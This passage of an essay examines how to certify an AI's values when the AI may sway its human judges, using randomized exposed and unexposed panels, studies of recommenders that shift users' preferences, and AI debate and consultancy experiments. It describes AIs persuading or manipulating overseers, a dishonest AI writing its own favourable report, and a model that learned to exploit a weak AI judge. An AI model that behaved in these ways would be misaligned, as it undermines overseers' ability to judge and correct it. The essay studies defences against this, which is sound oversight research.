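A judgment recorded before exposure lets a certifier compare a person with their earlier self. The AI safety researcher David Krueger described another comparison in a comment on *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* (Armstrong, 2018), a forum post. He imagined two copies of himself making the same decision, copy A with some AI helpers and copy B without them, and disagreeing. He was more inclined to trust B, because the helpers might have had an undesirable influence on A.

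He was thinking of training schemes in which AI helpers inform a human judge, for instance by debating in front of them. Such a scheme should reach in seconds the same decision the judge would have reached alone after thinking for as long as they liked, perhaps billions of years. Researchers can check this on questions that a judge can settle quickly unaided. On the harder questions, which are the reason for having helpers, there is no unaided decision to compare with.

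One reply, apparently Krueger's own from later in the same thread, is that a person with advisers should do at least as well as the same person without them, given the same time, because the person is in charge, like a chief executive, and can ignore all the advice.

A could ignore the advice, but might not. The investors in Greubel and colleagues' study could also have ignored their chatbot, yet many followed its advice and chose the worse fund. The freedom to ignore advice protects only people who can tell when to ignore it, and someone whom an adviser has persuaded seldom sees a reason to.

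B could still be wrong because it missed something a helper would have pointed out. But the copies started out identical, so any difference between their conclusions comes from either the helpers or chance.

### From two copies to two groups

Nobody can copy a person, so a real comparison needs two groups. A lottery decides who meets the AI, and everyone answers the same question at the end. The groups will then resemble each other in age, politics, trust in machines and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The AI's influence on approval is the gap

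gap = (share of the exposed group who approve) − (share of the unexposed panel who approve).

Comparing an AI's users with people who have chosen not to use it would be easier but much less informative, because people who already like an AI are more likely to use it.

Suppose the county with the rural clinics recruits 800 residents and picks 400 of them at random to spend two hours talking to its AI. All 800 read the same sample of its past recommendations. At the end, 72% of the exposed residents approve of the AI's priorities, against 48% of the panel. The gap is 24 points, with a 95% margin of error of

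1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28/400 + 0.48 × 0.52/400) ≈ 0.066,

or about 7 points. The county can be fairly confident that two hours with the AI raise approval by somewhere between 17 and 31 points.

With 12 people in each group, the same percentages would have a margin of about 38 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 62. The result might be nine approvals out of 12 against six out of 12. Even if the AI had no influence, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in more than a quarter of such experiments. The comparison could therefore fail to detect an AI that had won over a quarter of a small team of overseers.

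The county needs far larger groups to detect smaller effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a 24-point gap, it needs about 60 people in each group. For a 10-point gap it needs about 400, and for a 5-point gap nearly 1,600.

Pre-exposure records help because the county can use them to subtract differences that existed before anyone encountered the AI. If people gave scores instead of yes-or-no answers, with a correlation of 0.8 between their earlier and later scores, adjusting for the earlier scores would cut the margin by 40%. For the team of 24, that is roughly equivalent to cutting it from 38 points to 23, which is still about as wide as the gap. A developer with a small team could instead measure the AI's influence on several hundred similar people and assume that the team is about as persuadable. But overseers know more about AI than most people and spend far more time with it, so their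 true figure could be lower or higher.

The two groups also have to stay comparable until the end. Suppose 60 of the 400 exposed residents get annoyed with the AI and go home, and 245 of the remaining 340, or 72%, approve. If all 60 would have refused, the true approval rate is 245 out of 400, or 61%, and the gap between the groups is 13 points instead of 24. The county should try to get a final answer from everyone it assigned, including the people who walked out.

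The certifier also has to decide what the panel does during those two hours. If the panel chats with an AI about an unrelated subject, as Hackenburg and colleagues' control group did, the comparison excludes any effect of simply talking with a machine. The certifier may prefer to include that effect, because an AI can win people over by being good company as well as by arguing.

### A gap shows influence, not error

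Comparing residents who talked to the AI with those who didn't can't tell the county which group is right. The percentages would be the same whether the conversations led residents to the correct verdict or the wrong one, so someone still has to check what the AI told people.

A small gap doesn't clear the AI either. Both groups may be making the same mistake, perhaps because the sample of past recommendations happened to leave out the bad ones. Influence in opposite directions can also cancel out. The 24-point gap is the share of residents the AI moved toward approval minus the share it moved away. The totals are consistent with anything from the AI changing the verdicts of 24% of residents, all toward approval, to it changing the verdicts of 80%, with 52% moving toward approval and 28% away.

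The gap is more directly useful for estimating how strongly an exposed person's approval indicates that the AI is good. That depends on *p*, the share of would-be refusers whom the AI wins over. Without the AI, 52% of residents would have refused. If the AI turned nobody against it, it won over 24 of every 52 would-be refusers, so *p* is about 0.46. In the earlier example, approval from judges whom nobody had persuaded tripled the odds that an AI is good. Persuasion at this rate lowers that multiplier from 3 to about 1.5. This calculation assumes that a good AI and a bad one would be equally persuasive, which an experiment on a single AI can't test.

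### Control groups in deliberative polls

Political scientists have used this kind of comparison to study how people change their minds through discussion. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and reads balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issues in moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another, before answering the questionnaire again. Opinions could have shifted because of something in the news that week, so in the better studies researchers ask the same questions of people who did not attend.

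Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn (2021) analysed one of the largest of these events in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, more than 500 registered American voters met near Dallas to discuss immigration, health care and three other subjects. A control group of 844 people stayed home and answered the same questions as the attendees. Among Republicans who attended, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats who attended, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's opinions changed far less, which makes it hard to attribute the attendees' shifts to the news.

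The organisers kept in touch with both groups, and in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues reported that participants and controls still differed a year later in how they intended to vote and how they voted. A certifier could also question both groups again after several months. If the gap has closed, the AI's influence has faded, as it mostly had when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again. If people are still using the AI, the gap may have grown.

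Leaving half the sample at home measures the effect of the whole weekend, including the briefing materials, the experts and the company of other participants. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier poll around New Haven, Connecticut, that isolated the effect of the discussions. Half the participants, chosen at random, first discussed whether to expand the local airport, while the other half first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue. Everyone answered questions before switching topics, so each half served as the control group for the other. The discussions changed opinions more on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on the airport, which was a familiar local dispute.

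A developer could use this design by having one half of a group discuss an AI's honesty with it while the other half discusses its political fairness. Nobody would have to go without the AI, though the comparison would miss any general goodwill the AI earned from both halves. The New Haven result is also a warning for certification, because most people have probably thought even less about an AI's values than about municipal tax revenue, so their opinions may be easy to change.

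Supporters of deliberative polls usually interpret the gap in the opposite way from Krueger. They think the opinions of people who attended are a better guide to what the public would want, given time and good information, than the opinions of those who stayed at home. They can defend this view because the organisers work to balance the materials and have no stake in the answer. But an AI arguing for its own values may have a stake, and nobody has balanced its case.

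### Estimating a group that no longer exists

Once nearly everyone uses an AI, a certifier may have no unexposed people left to recruit. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to estimate what unexposed people would have been like. When developers train a recommender system to keep users engaged over the long term, like the article recommender described earlier, the system scores better if it makes users' tastes easier to satisfy.

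People's tastes change even without a recommender, so the researchers wanted to separate the recommender's influence from what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the shifts that would occur in someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such person exists, so the researchers instead used a person whose recommendations are random.

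Their method starts with records of what users were shown and what they chose. A model learns from these records to predict how a user's preferences will change. The researchers then run the model forward twice, once with the recommender they want to test and once with random recommendations. They calculate how much the user would have valued the items they chose under the tested recommender if their tastes had developed naturally. A large drop in value suggests that the recommender has changed the user to suit its recommendations.

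They tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The table shows the total score of the users' choices over the simulation, measured against each of three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
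| Long-term, rewarded for satisfying all three | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The second recommender is the best of the three when judged by the preferences users had at the time, but the worst when judged by the preferences they would have had without it. Its two scores differ by 8.6, compared with 0.7 for the third recommender, which had about 30% less engagement.

The simulated users' preferences also drifted under random recommendations, roughly opposite to the direction in which the engagement-seeking recommenders pushed them. Comparing users' final preferences only with their starting ones would therefore have understated the push.

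These were favourable conditions for the method. The researchers had built a simulated world in which a recommender could gain by changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that real users' preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to model. The learned model also overrated the manipulative recommender, putting its total across the three measures at 8.9 instead of the true 6.3, although it still ranked that recommender below the one that took all three into account. It is also hard to see what the chatbot equivalent of random recommendations would be. An assistant that gave random answers would be useless, and people who stopped using it would turn to something else, perhaps another chatbot.

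### When the exposed and unexposed selves disagree

A later paper gives the comparison a general form and then asks whose preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent everything that affects how a person evaluates an AI's actions, including beliefs and moods, by a state *θ* that can change at each step. They compare the AI's policy, *π*, with an inaction policy that always does nothing. The AI influences the person if

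P(*θ*₀, …, *θ*_{H−1} | *π*) ≠ P(*θ*₀, …, *θ*_{H−1} | inaction),

where *H* is the number of steps. In other words, the person's states have a different probability of unfolding in some particular way with the AI than without it. The approval gap compares only the totals at the end. This definition follows each person's path, so it would also register the case in which 52% of residents moved one way and 28% the other.

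In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Before the AI influences him, Bob does not want to be shown them, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the AI turns him into one, he will always want to see them. Judged by his feelings at the time, the first showing scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so an AI that maximises the total of these scores will convert him whenever it has at least three steps. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the converted Bob.

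The mathematics alone doesn't establish whether the AI's influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence seem desirable. If the AI were giving Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, the same numbers could describe a good teacher. A certifier who has only the two groups' approval rates can't tell good influence from bad either.

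One option is to score the AI's actions by the preferences the person would have had without it. This rules out any improvement on what would have happened naturally, which is a serious loss if the AI is a tutor or a therapist. It also doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, and by his uninfluenced preferences he would want it to. But once he lives as a poet he hates it, and each further step scores −10 by his new preferences. An AI that still followed his uninfluenced preferences would keep him in a life he no longer wanted.

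Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including a person's initial, current and final preferences. They find that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many cases, the AI may do nothing. The cautious standards include forbidding the AI to alter how a person's preferences develop, and also their own proposal. It requires every self the person could become to prefer the AI's behaviour to having no AI. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this requirement.

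A certification rule modelled on this proposal would require approval from both groups. The county's AI would fail, since 72% of the exposed residents approve of it but only 48% of the panel do. The rule protects against an AI that wins approval only by persuasion, but it would also reject a good AI whose merits people can't see until someone explains them. Rejecting some good AIs may be acceptable when a mistake would be hard to reverse, but may be too strict for a program that plans bus routes.

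### The advertisement and the other possible selves

Christiano and colleagues extend the comparison to other versions of the same person. Suppose you watch a ten-second advertisement chosen for you by a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your time to making them. Nothing in those five years of thinking looks wrong, even on close inspection. An AI that serves your considered judgment would conclude that the advertisement was good for you.

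Suppose you watch one of 1,000 possible advertisements, and it convinces you that a life of making paperclips is splendid. You had no strong preference among them beforehand, because you didn't know how they would affect you. If the other 999 would each have left you thinking that such a life is a bad outcome, the AI should go with that judgment. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement worked, or even notice that it manipulated you. The method relies on subtle manipulation being rare by default, since it happens only when somebody selects their actions very carefully.

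Good arguments can be rare too, and one of the 1,000 advertisements might contain an insight that nobody else would have given you. The proposal partly addresses this by averaging only over possibilities that look equally good to you beforehand. If you knew that one advertisement was a warning about a medicine you take, you would prefer to see it, and the views of your other selves would not count. But their views would still outweigh an argument whose value you can recognise only after hearing it.

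The possible selves exist only in the AI's predictions, so the method needs an AI that predicts them well and reports them truthfully. This is easiest when the danger comes from the AI's own actions, because the AI already considers many of those and predicts where each would lead. To defend you from the marketer, it would also have to consider what the marketer could have done instead. It might know that somebody is trying to influence you but be unable to work out which options they considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that general reasoning about an opponent's aims would be enough, but they describe this as far from certain.

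A developer could try a rough version of this comparison with real people by assigning them at random to several AI systems. If the people who talked to one system ended up with an opinion that almost nobody in the other groups shared, that system would deserve a closer look. The test would miss any slant that all the systems share, and they may well share one if developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

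### When the majority of possible selves is wrong

The original proposal includes a counterexample. People are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose a slight change to either would do no immediate harm but would gradually make people lose their reason, too slowly for an outside observer to notice. An AI that considered many possible atmospheres would find that people went mad in most of them, and that the sane people breathing ordinary air were in the minority. By the same reasoning used to rule out the advertisement, the AI would conclude that madness was the correct result of careful thought.

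The method cannot distinguish the advertisement from the air, because in both cases a very specific condition leads to an unusual conclusion, whether that condition is somebody's manipulation or something people need in order to think properly. Social conditions could pose the same problem. For example, if most possible upbringings left people unable to read, the illiterate selves would win a vote among possible selves.

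The proposed fix is to presume in favour of the average but let other arguments override that presumption. One such argument is that a situation closely resembles the conditions people are adapted to, as ordinary air does. The AI wouldn't need to know why a different atmosphere drives people mad. It could follow a general rule of keeping individuals and groups in conditions like those they are used to, and look for the closest match when something new is unavoidable. If unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AIs to make changes slowly.

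Christiano and colleagues reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened if nobody had asked the AI, because that default may already contain other sophisticated manipulators. In the advertisement example, the default is to see what the marketer chose.

They are fairly unworried about the atmosphere problem, since no intelligent opponent is trying to exploit it and slow, conservative steps may be enough. They see it as a general difficulty that humanity will face if technology changes people's surroundings quickly. But the repair reintroduces a judgment that the vote was supposed to make unnecessary, because somebody has to decide which features of the past kept people reasonable. Resemblance to the past counts in favour of ordinary air, but it also counts in favour of propaganda and a great deal of bad medicine.

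### Choosing the world to compare with

A real panel has the same problem, because its members are influenced by their surroundings and the people they listen to. Krueger's copy B is a good standard only if nobody has been trying to influence B. Armstrong made a similar point about a definition he and Krueger had been discussing, in which human values are roughly what people would answer after thousands of years of reflection. Someone could coerce or trick them during those years, so the definition must also specify the circumstances in which they reflect.

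Suppose the company that runs the county's rural clinics has campaigned against the AI for six months. The panel's 48% then includes the effect of the campaign. In a neighbouring district that the campaign never reached, 65% of residents approve after reading the same recommendations. The AI's influence is 24 points measured against the county's own panel, but the exposed residents are only 7 points more favourable than the neighbours, so the AI may have mostly undone the effect of the campaign.

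Because a lottery created the county's own panel, the 24 points reliably measure what the AI adds to everything else that residents hear. The neighbours give some idea of what people would think without either the AI or the campaign, but no lottery assigned them to their district, and they may approve more simply because they have better roads and need the clinics less. If the county has the money, it could instead add a third group drawn by the same lottery and give its members an independent reply to the campaign. That would show how much of the rise in approval a source other than the AI could produce.

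The choice of comparison group would also be harder with many AI systems in use. People on a panel who have never used the county's AI may use other chatbots every day, and they can also be influenced through neighbours and the news. A panel of people who use rival chatbots is acceptable if the certifier wants to know whether this AI is more persuasive than its rivals. If the worry is that all of them push in the same direction, the certifier may have to use old records or estimates like those for the simulated recommender users.

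Whoever runs the comparison should choose the baseline and publish it before the results come in. In the county's case, if they could choose the baseline afterwards, a developer would report 7 points and the clinic company would report 24.

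## What judges lose by not hearing the arguments

Insulated judges, pre-exposure records and unexposed panels all give weight to verdicts that people reach without hearing the AI's arguments. Those verdicts will be wrong whenever the AI is right for a reason nobody on the panel has thought of. The more an AI knows that its judges don't, the more often this will happen.

Suppose the county's AI recommends ending a cancer screening programme for healthy adults. Insulated judges see only that it would cut a popular service that finds tumours early, and 80% of them mark the decision as bad. The AI's reason is that most of the tumours this programme finds would never have caused symptoms, so the programme leads to many needless operations and saves hardly any lives. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, a familiar problem with some kinds of screening that few people would think of unprompted. The judges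 would give a better score to a less knowledgeable AI that kept the programme.

Insulating judges therefore favours AI systems whose decisions look good without an explanation. A developer who trained an AI on these judges' verdicts would teach it to do what people already expect.

Researchers can measure what judges lose when the questions have known answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1% and majority votes 80.6%, so anyone who ignored the AI lost at least 7 points of accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy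 to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its conclusions. Judges who had not heard the AI's opinion still had information it lacked, but on most sentences they would have done better to copy its verdict.

### Why free evidence should never hurt

A well-known mathematical result, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, seems to imply that no judge should ever refuse to listen. If a rational person has a decision to make, looking at free evidence first never lowers the expected value of the decision, and raises it if the evidence might change what they do. According to Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Janina Hosiasson had already proved this in 1931, and Frank Ramsey knew the result but never published it.

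Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government that must apply one tax system to the whole country chooses the one with the best total result. If it can choose a different system for each state, it can't do worse, because it could still choose the same one everywhere. Looking at evidence gives a person the same freedom, since they can choose the best action for each thing they might learn. In symbols,

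Σ_p max_a Σ_h P(*h*, *p*) · *a*(*h*) ≥ max_a Σ_p Σ_h P(*h*, *p*) · *a*(*h*),

where *p* runs over the things the person might learn, *h* over the possible states of the world and *a* over the available actions, and *a*(*h*) is the payoff of an action in a given state. The left side is the expected value of looking first, and the right side is the expected value of deciding without looking.

The result depends on how the person treats the evidence. Suppose approving a good AI is worth 1, approving a bad one costs 1 and refusing is worth 0. A judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is good, so without further evidence they refuse. An independent inspector's report would be favourable 90% of the time for a good AI and 30% of the time for a bad one. If the judge approves only after a favourable report, the expected value is

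0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

Suppose the AI writes the report itself and always makes it favourable. A judge who knows this learns nothing from the report and refuses as before. A judge who reads it as if the inspector had written it thinks the AI is 67% likely to be good, and so always approves, for an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

| | Judge doesn't read the report | Judge allows for who wrote it | Judge takes it at face value |
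|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector writes the report | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| AI writes the report | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Good's proof assumes that people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, taking account of how the evidence reached them. For a judge, that includes allowing for who wrote the report. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that the result can fail for people who take a signal at face value, forget things, think wishfully or cling to old beliefs.

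The proof also requires that people know in advance that they will reason properly. Someone who expects to be misled has a good reason not to listen, even if they would feel perfectly rational afterwards.

Good's result also assumes that people want the same things before and after they look at the evidence. Carla, the resident who judged the county's AI before and after talking to it, came away with a new view about imposing heavy burdens on a few people, so the result doesn't guarantee that her later verdict was better by her original standards.

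Finally, hearing the arguments must not change the facts that the decision depends on. This condition is reasonable for a single verdict on a finished system, but it fails in training, where judges who listen to arguments reward persuasive systems and so change the kind of AI they face next.

Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can harm even someone who reasons flawlessly. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is odd. In the same way, it favours "odd" when the truth is even. Anyone offered bets on odd and even should decide before looking, because a glance would always lead them to the losing bet. Philosophers disagree about whether this correctly describes what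 someone learns from a glance. A judge is in a similar but less exotic position if they expect an AI to argue well for approval whatever its values are.

### When listening pays

An imperfect judge can still work out whether listening is a good bet. Suppose a judge is right 65% of the time alone, 85% after hearing an honest adviser and 35% after hearing a dishonest one. If *h* is the chance that the adviser is honest, listening pays when

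0.85*h* + 0.35(1 − *h*) > 0.65,

which means when *h* is above 0.6. If honesty and dishonesty are equally likely, the judge who listens is right 60% of the time and would do better alone. If the chance of honesty is 90%, the judge who listens is right 80% of the time, and insulation costs 15 points.

These invented figures are close to the real ones from Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment, which would put the threshold at about 57%.

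Stronger persuasion makes the adviser's honesty matter more. If an adviser could win every argument, the judge would always adopt the adviser's verdict and would be right only when the adviser was honest and correct. Listening would then improve the judge's accuracy only if the chance of honesty was higher than the judge's accuracy without the adviser, here 65%. If the judge resisted better and was still right 55% of the time after hearing a dishonest adviser, that threshold would fall to a third.

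A patient deciding whether to listen to a surgeon can estimate the surgeon's honesty from licences, references and past results. In certification, much of the certifier's task is to estimate how likely the AI is to be honest about its values. If the certifier must be 60% sure of the AI's honesty before its case is worth hearing, the case can't provide that assurance. The AI's accuracy on questions that people can check also helps little, because a dishonest AI has an incentive to answer those accurately. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as independently kept records of what the AI did when it could gain by deceiving people.

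The threshold can be much higher for a panel than for a single judge. Suppose 101 judges decide by majority vote, each is right 65% of the time alone, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 99.9% of the time. If all 101 listen to the same AI, the majority is almost certain to be right if the AI is honest and wrong if it is dishonest. Listening therefore improves the panel's verdict only if the chance that the AI is honest is above about 99.9%.

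Real judges, however, share many of their mistakes. People who have never heard of overdiagnosis won't correct one another about it, and each of them might be right about the screening decision only 40% of the time. A majority of 101 such judges would be wrong about 98% of the time, so letting them hear an explanation would be worthwhile even if there were only a small chance that it was honest. Insulating a large panel is therefore a good policy on questions that ordinary people usually get right and a bad one on questions where they tend to make the same mistake, but a certifier may not know which kind of question they have.

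### No adviser, one adviser or two

Experiments on AI oversight have compared judges who decide alone with judges who hear an AI. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer, usually chosen at random so that it is wrong half the time. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 in the hope that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

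The experiment most favourable to hearing the arguments is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which asked judges about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI advisers had read the stories and could quote them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people already had opinions. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

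*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as either the adviser or the debaters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the AI's arguments.

| Judges | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
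|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI models | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

Two opposing advisers helped in every row. A single adviser helped a lot when judges had no other source of information, because even an adviser arguing for the wrong answer gave them real quotations from the story. A single adviser who was wrong half the time did not help on COVID-19 and the scientific claims, where judges already had some basis for judging.

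In Rahman and colleagues' combined sessions, judges who heard a single adviser ended up right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't, compared with 61% before they heard it. Listening would therefore have improved the judges' accuracy overall if the adviser had been right more than about 52% of the time, but it was right 49% of the time. The judges showed some discernment, since a correct adviser changed the minds of 75% of those who had started out wrong, while an incorrect one changed the minds of 51% of those who had started out right.

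The improvement from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment looks larger than it probably is. The people who saw a debate happened to start 10 points below the people who heard one adviser, which left more room to improve. Their final accuracy was 9 points higher, but at 57.6% it was still not far above chance. Combining judges' votes helped more. When small groups who had seen a debate voted, with confident votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate brought no clear benefit.

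Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as both debaters did. A skilled debater gained more when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. If these results hold for stronger systems, a lone AI arguing its own case will become a worse source of information as it improves, while an AI with a capable opponent could become a better one.

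### When the judge can see the evidence

Hearing two advisers is sometimes no better than hearing none. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. It also helped most judges do better than they did alone when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. In mathematics, logic and other subjects where everyone had the same information, it helped little or not at all. On the article questions, judges did best when they got the article and no arguments.

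That last result matters most for insulation, because those judges were in effect insulated and well informed. What a judge loses by not hearing the arguments depends on what they receive instead. Ben, who judged the county's clinic plan from a table of travel times, was well placed to spot a misleading average. The judges of the screening programme would have needed the results of screening trials, and someone would have had to know that those results mattered. Judges are worse off still if they hear the arguments without the evidence. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) found in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that model judges who lacked the source documents could not recognise manipulation on factual questions.

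A lone adviser can also mislead the judge by obscuring the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this caused many of people's mistakes. Khan and colleagues found much the same in the transcripts of their judges' errors, where the most common failure with a single adviser was that the judge never extracted the quotation that would have settled the question.

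Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because people are slow and expensive. But models don't reliably benefit from debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after hearing from a single adviser.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation of when a critic helps a judge. They had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge the solutions, with or without a critic. In three of the five model pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions,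 and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its claims without checking them. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a certifier could get much of the value of debate from one good critic.

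Opposition also helps in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems quickly learned to exploit the errors of a weaker AI judge when the judge heard only from that model. When a critic opposed the model, the judge stayed accurate throughout. But the two players had to be carefully balanced, because without limits on them the critic tended to exploit the judge instead.

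All these experiments had answer keys, and the debaters had opposite goals. A debate about whether an AI's values are good might have neither. If both debaters are copies of the AI being assessed, they may share the flaw the debate is supposed to reveal, and there would be no answer key to show that both had left it out.

### Moral questions

The honesty threshold can't be calculated this way for moral questions, because nobody can count how often a judge is right about them. Many philosophers also think that deferring to others is a poor way to form moral beliefs. Someone who relies only on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong doesn't understand why it would be wrong, even if the friend is correct. Hearing arguments is more valuable if people weigh the reasons than if they simply adopt the conclusion.

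*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *Cognition*) tested which of these things people do. It used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some believed that ChatGPT had written it, and others believed that a human with a doctorate in philosophy had. They rated the human as more reliable, but the advice influenced both groups about equally.

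In the second, 490 people first asked an AI adviser for help with other problems. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice, such as telling one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants. When this adviser then gave sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, it moved people as much as an adviser that had been helpful all along, even though people's ratings showed that they had noticed the difference. A certifier therefore can't assume that judges who have good evidence about an AI's reliability will use that evidence when they listen to the AI.

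In the third experiment, with 663 people, the adviser always recommended the selfish option but gave either plausible reasons, no reasons (only a restatement of the dilemma) or absurd ones, such as the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels. Advice with plausible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Across those two groups, people moved about 8 points toward the selfish option. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether moral advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

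If judges treat an AI's moral arguments like this, they lose little by not hearing them, because the arguments wouldn't have improved their reasoning. But the experiment may understate the effect of reasons. Its plausible reasons were ones most people would think of anyway, such as that an extra $100 is useful, and the version without reasons still reminded readers of the higher price. An argument that pointed out something people had overlooked, such as the patients' consent forms in Carla's case, might have a different effect. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, persuasion depended heavily on facts and counterarguments. People probably both defer to bare recommendations and learn from new facts, and a certifier would want to prevent only the deference.

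### Mill and Fantl on hearing opponents

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing the other side in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that anyone who refuses to hear it because they are sure it is false assumes they can't be mistaken. It may be partly true and supply something the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will come to hold the accepted view as a prejudice, without understanding its grounds.

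Mill thought people should hear an argument from someone who believes it and will defend it as well as possible, because their own teachers are likely to present it in a weak form. A neutral summary of the AI's case that county staff write for the judges would not meet this standard.

Mill's argument relies on people being able to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He didn't think that truth always wins, and he called the idea that it always survives persecution a pleasant falsehood. But he was writing about disputes between people of broadly similar abilities, where someone could usually argue back. That assumption is less safe with an AI that beats champion debaters at persuasion than it was in Mill's time.

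Mill gives the example of the Catholic Church, which heard a "devil's advocate" before declaring someone a saint. The advocate's job was to say everything that could be said against the candidate. A certifier who hears the AI's critics but not the AI is following this example, though Mill would have wanted the certifier to hear the AI's defence as well.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues for an exception in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He holds that people can know a conclusion is false even when they find every step of an argument for it convincing and can't locate the mistake. For example, well-known "proofs" that 1 equals 2 hide a division by zero, and someone who can't find the error should still be sure there is one. Whether a person can find the flaw depends largely on how clever they and the arguer are, so failing to find it may be weak evidence that the argument is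 sound.

Fantl understands open-mindedness as a willingness to be moved by an argument that one can't find a flaw in. If people already know that the conclusion is false, being open-minded in this sense puts their knowledge at risk and gains them nothing. Engaging with the argument while keeping a closed mind is often wrong too, because it can mislead the other person into thinking that a good enough argument would make a difference. He concludes that in some cases people should not engage at all.

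An obvious objection is that this seems to license dogmatism. Saul Kripke posed a similar puzzle. If I know something, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems I may ignore all such evidence. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge, so someone who has heard a strong counterargument may no longer know what they knew before. Fantl answers that hearing such an argument doesn't always destroy knowledge, particularly when people have good reason to expect clever arguments for false conclusions.

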